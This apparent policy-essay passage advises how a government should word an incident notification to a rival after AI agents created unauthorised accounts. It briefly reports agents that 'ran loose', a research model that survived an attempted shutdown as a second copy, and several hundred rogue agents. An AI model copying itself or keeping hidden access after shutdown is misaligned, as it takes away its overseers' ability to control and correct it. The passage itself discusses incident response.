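Some facts are convincing because a hostile sender would not want to reveal them. An attacker that handed over a list of the accounts it had created, for example, would lose its way back in. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sender would provide an accurate list 80% of the time if its agents had run loose and 10% of the time if it had attacked deliberately. The list is then eight times as likely after an accident as after an attack, so a rival that had thought the two equally likely would become 89% sure that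 the incident was an accident. The victim can also use the list to find and delete the accounts, so here usefulness and credibility do not conflict.

The list has to be accurate, however. In July, OpenAI believed it had shut down its research model, then found another copy. If a sender similarly overlooked an account and left it off the list, the rival could take the omission as proof that the sender meant to keep access. The sender should state in the notification that the list may be incomplete and promise an update by a fixed date.

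Other people may publish what the sender withholds. If Washington had sent Beijing a coarse notification about the Hugging Face intrusion in July, anyone could have filled in much of the missing detail from public reports by the end of August. It would still have protected some facts for several weeks, long enough to patch a software flaw but not to change how a company monitors its research.

Before it trims a draft, a sender should therefore find out what the victim knows and what its own companies intend to publish. Withholding a fact that the victim is about to release gains nothing and makes the notification look evasive. The sender should be vague only about facts that no one but it and the developer can see, such as when an alarm first went off. It should also avoid any statement that later evidence could contradict. "Several hundred agents" would still have been true after the METR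 and Redwood count, but "a small number of agents" would have proved false and made both this warning and the sender's next one less credible.
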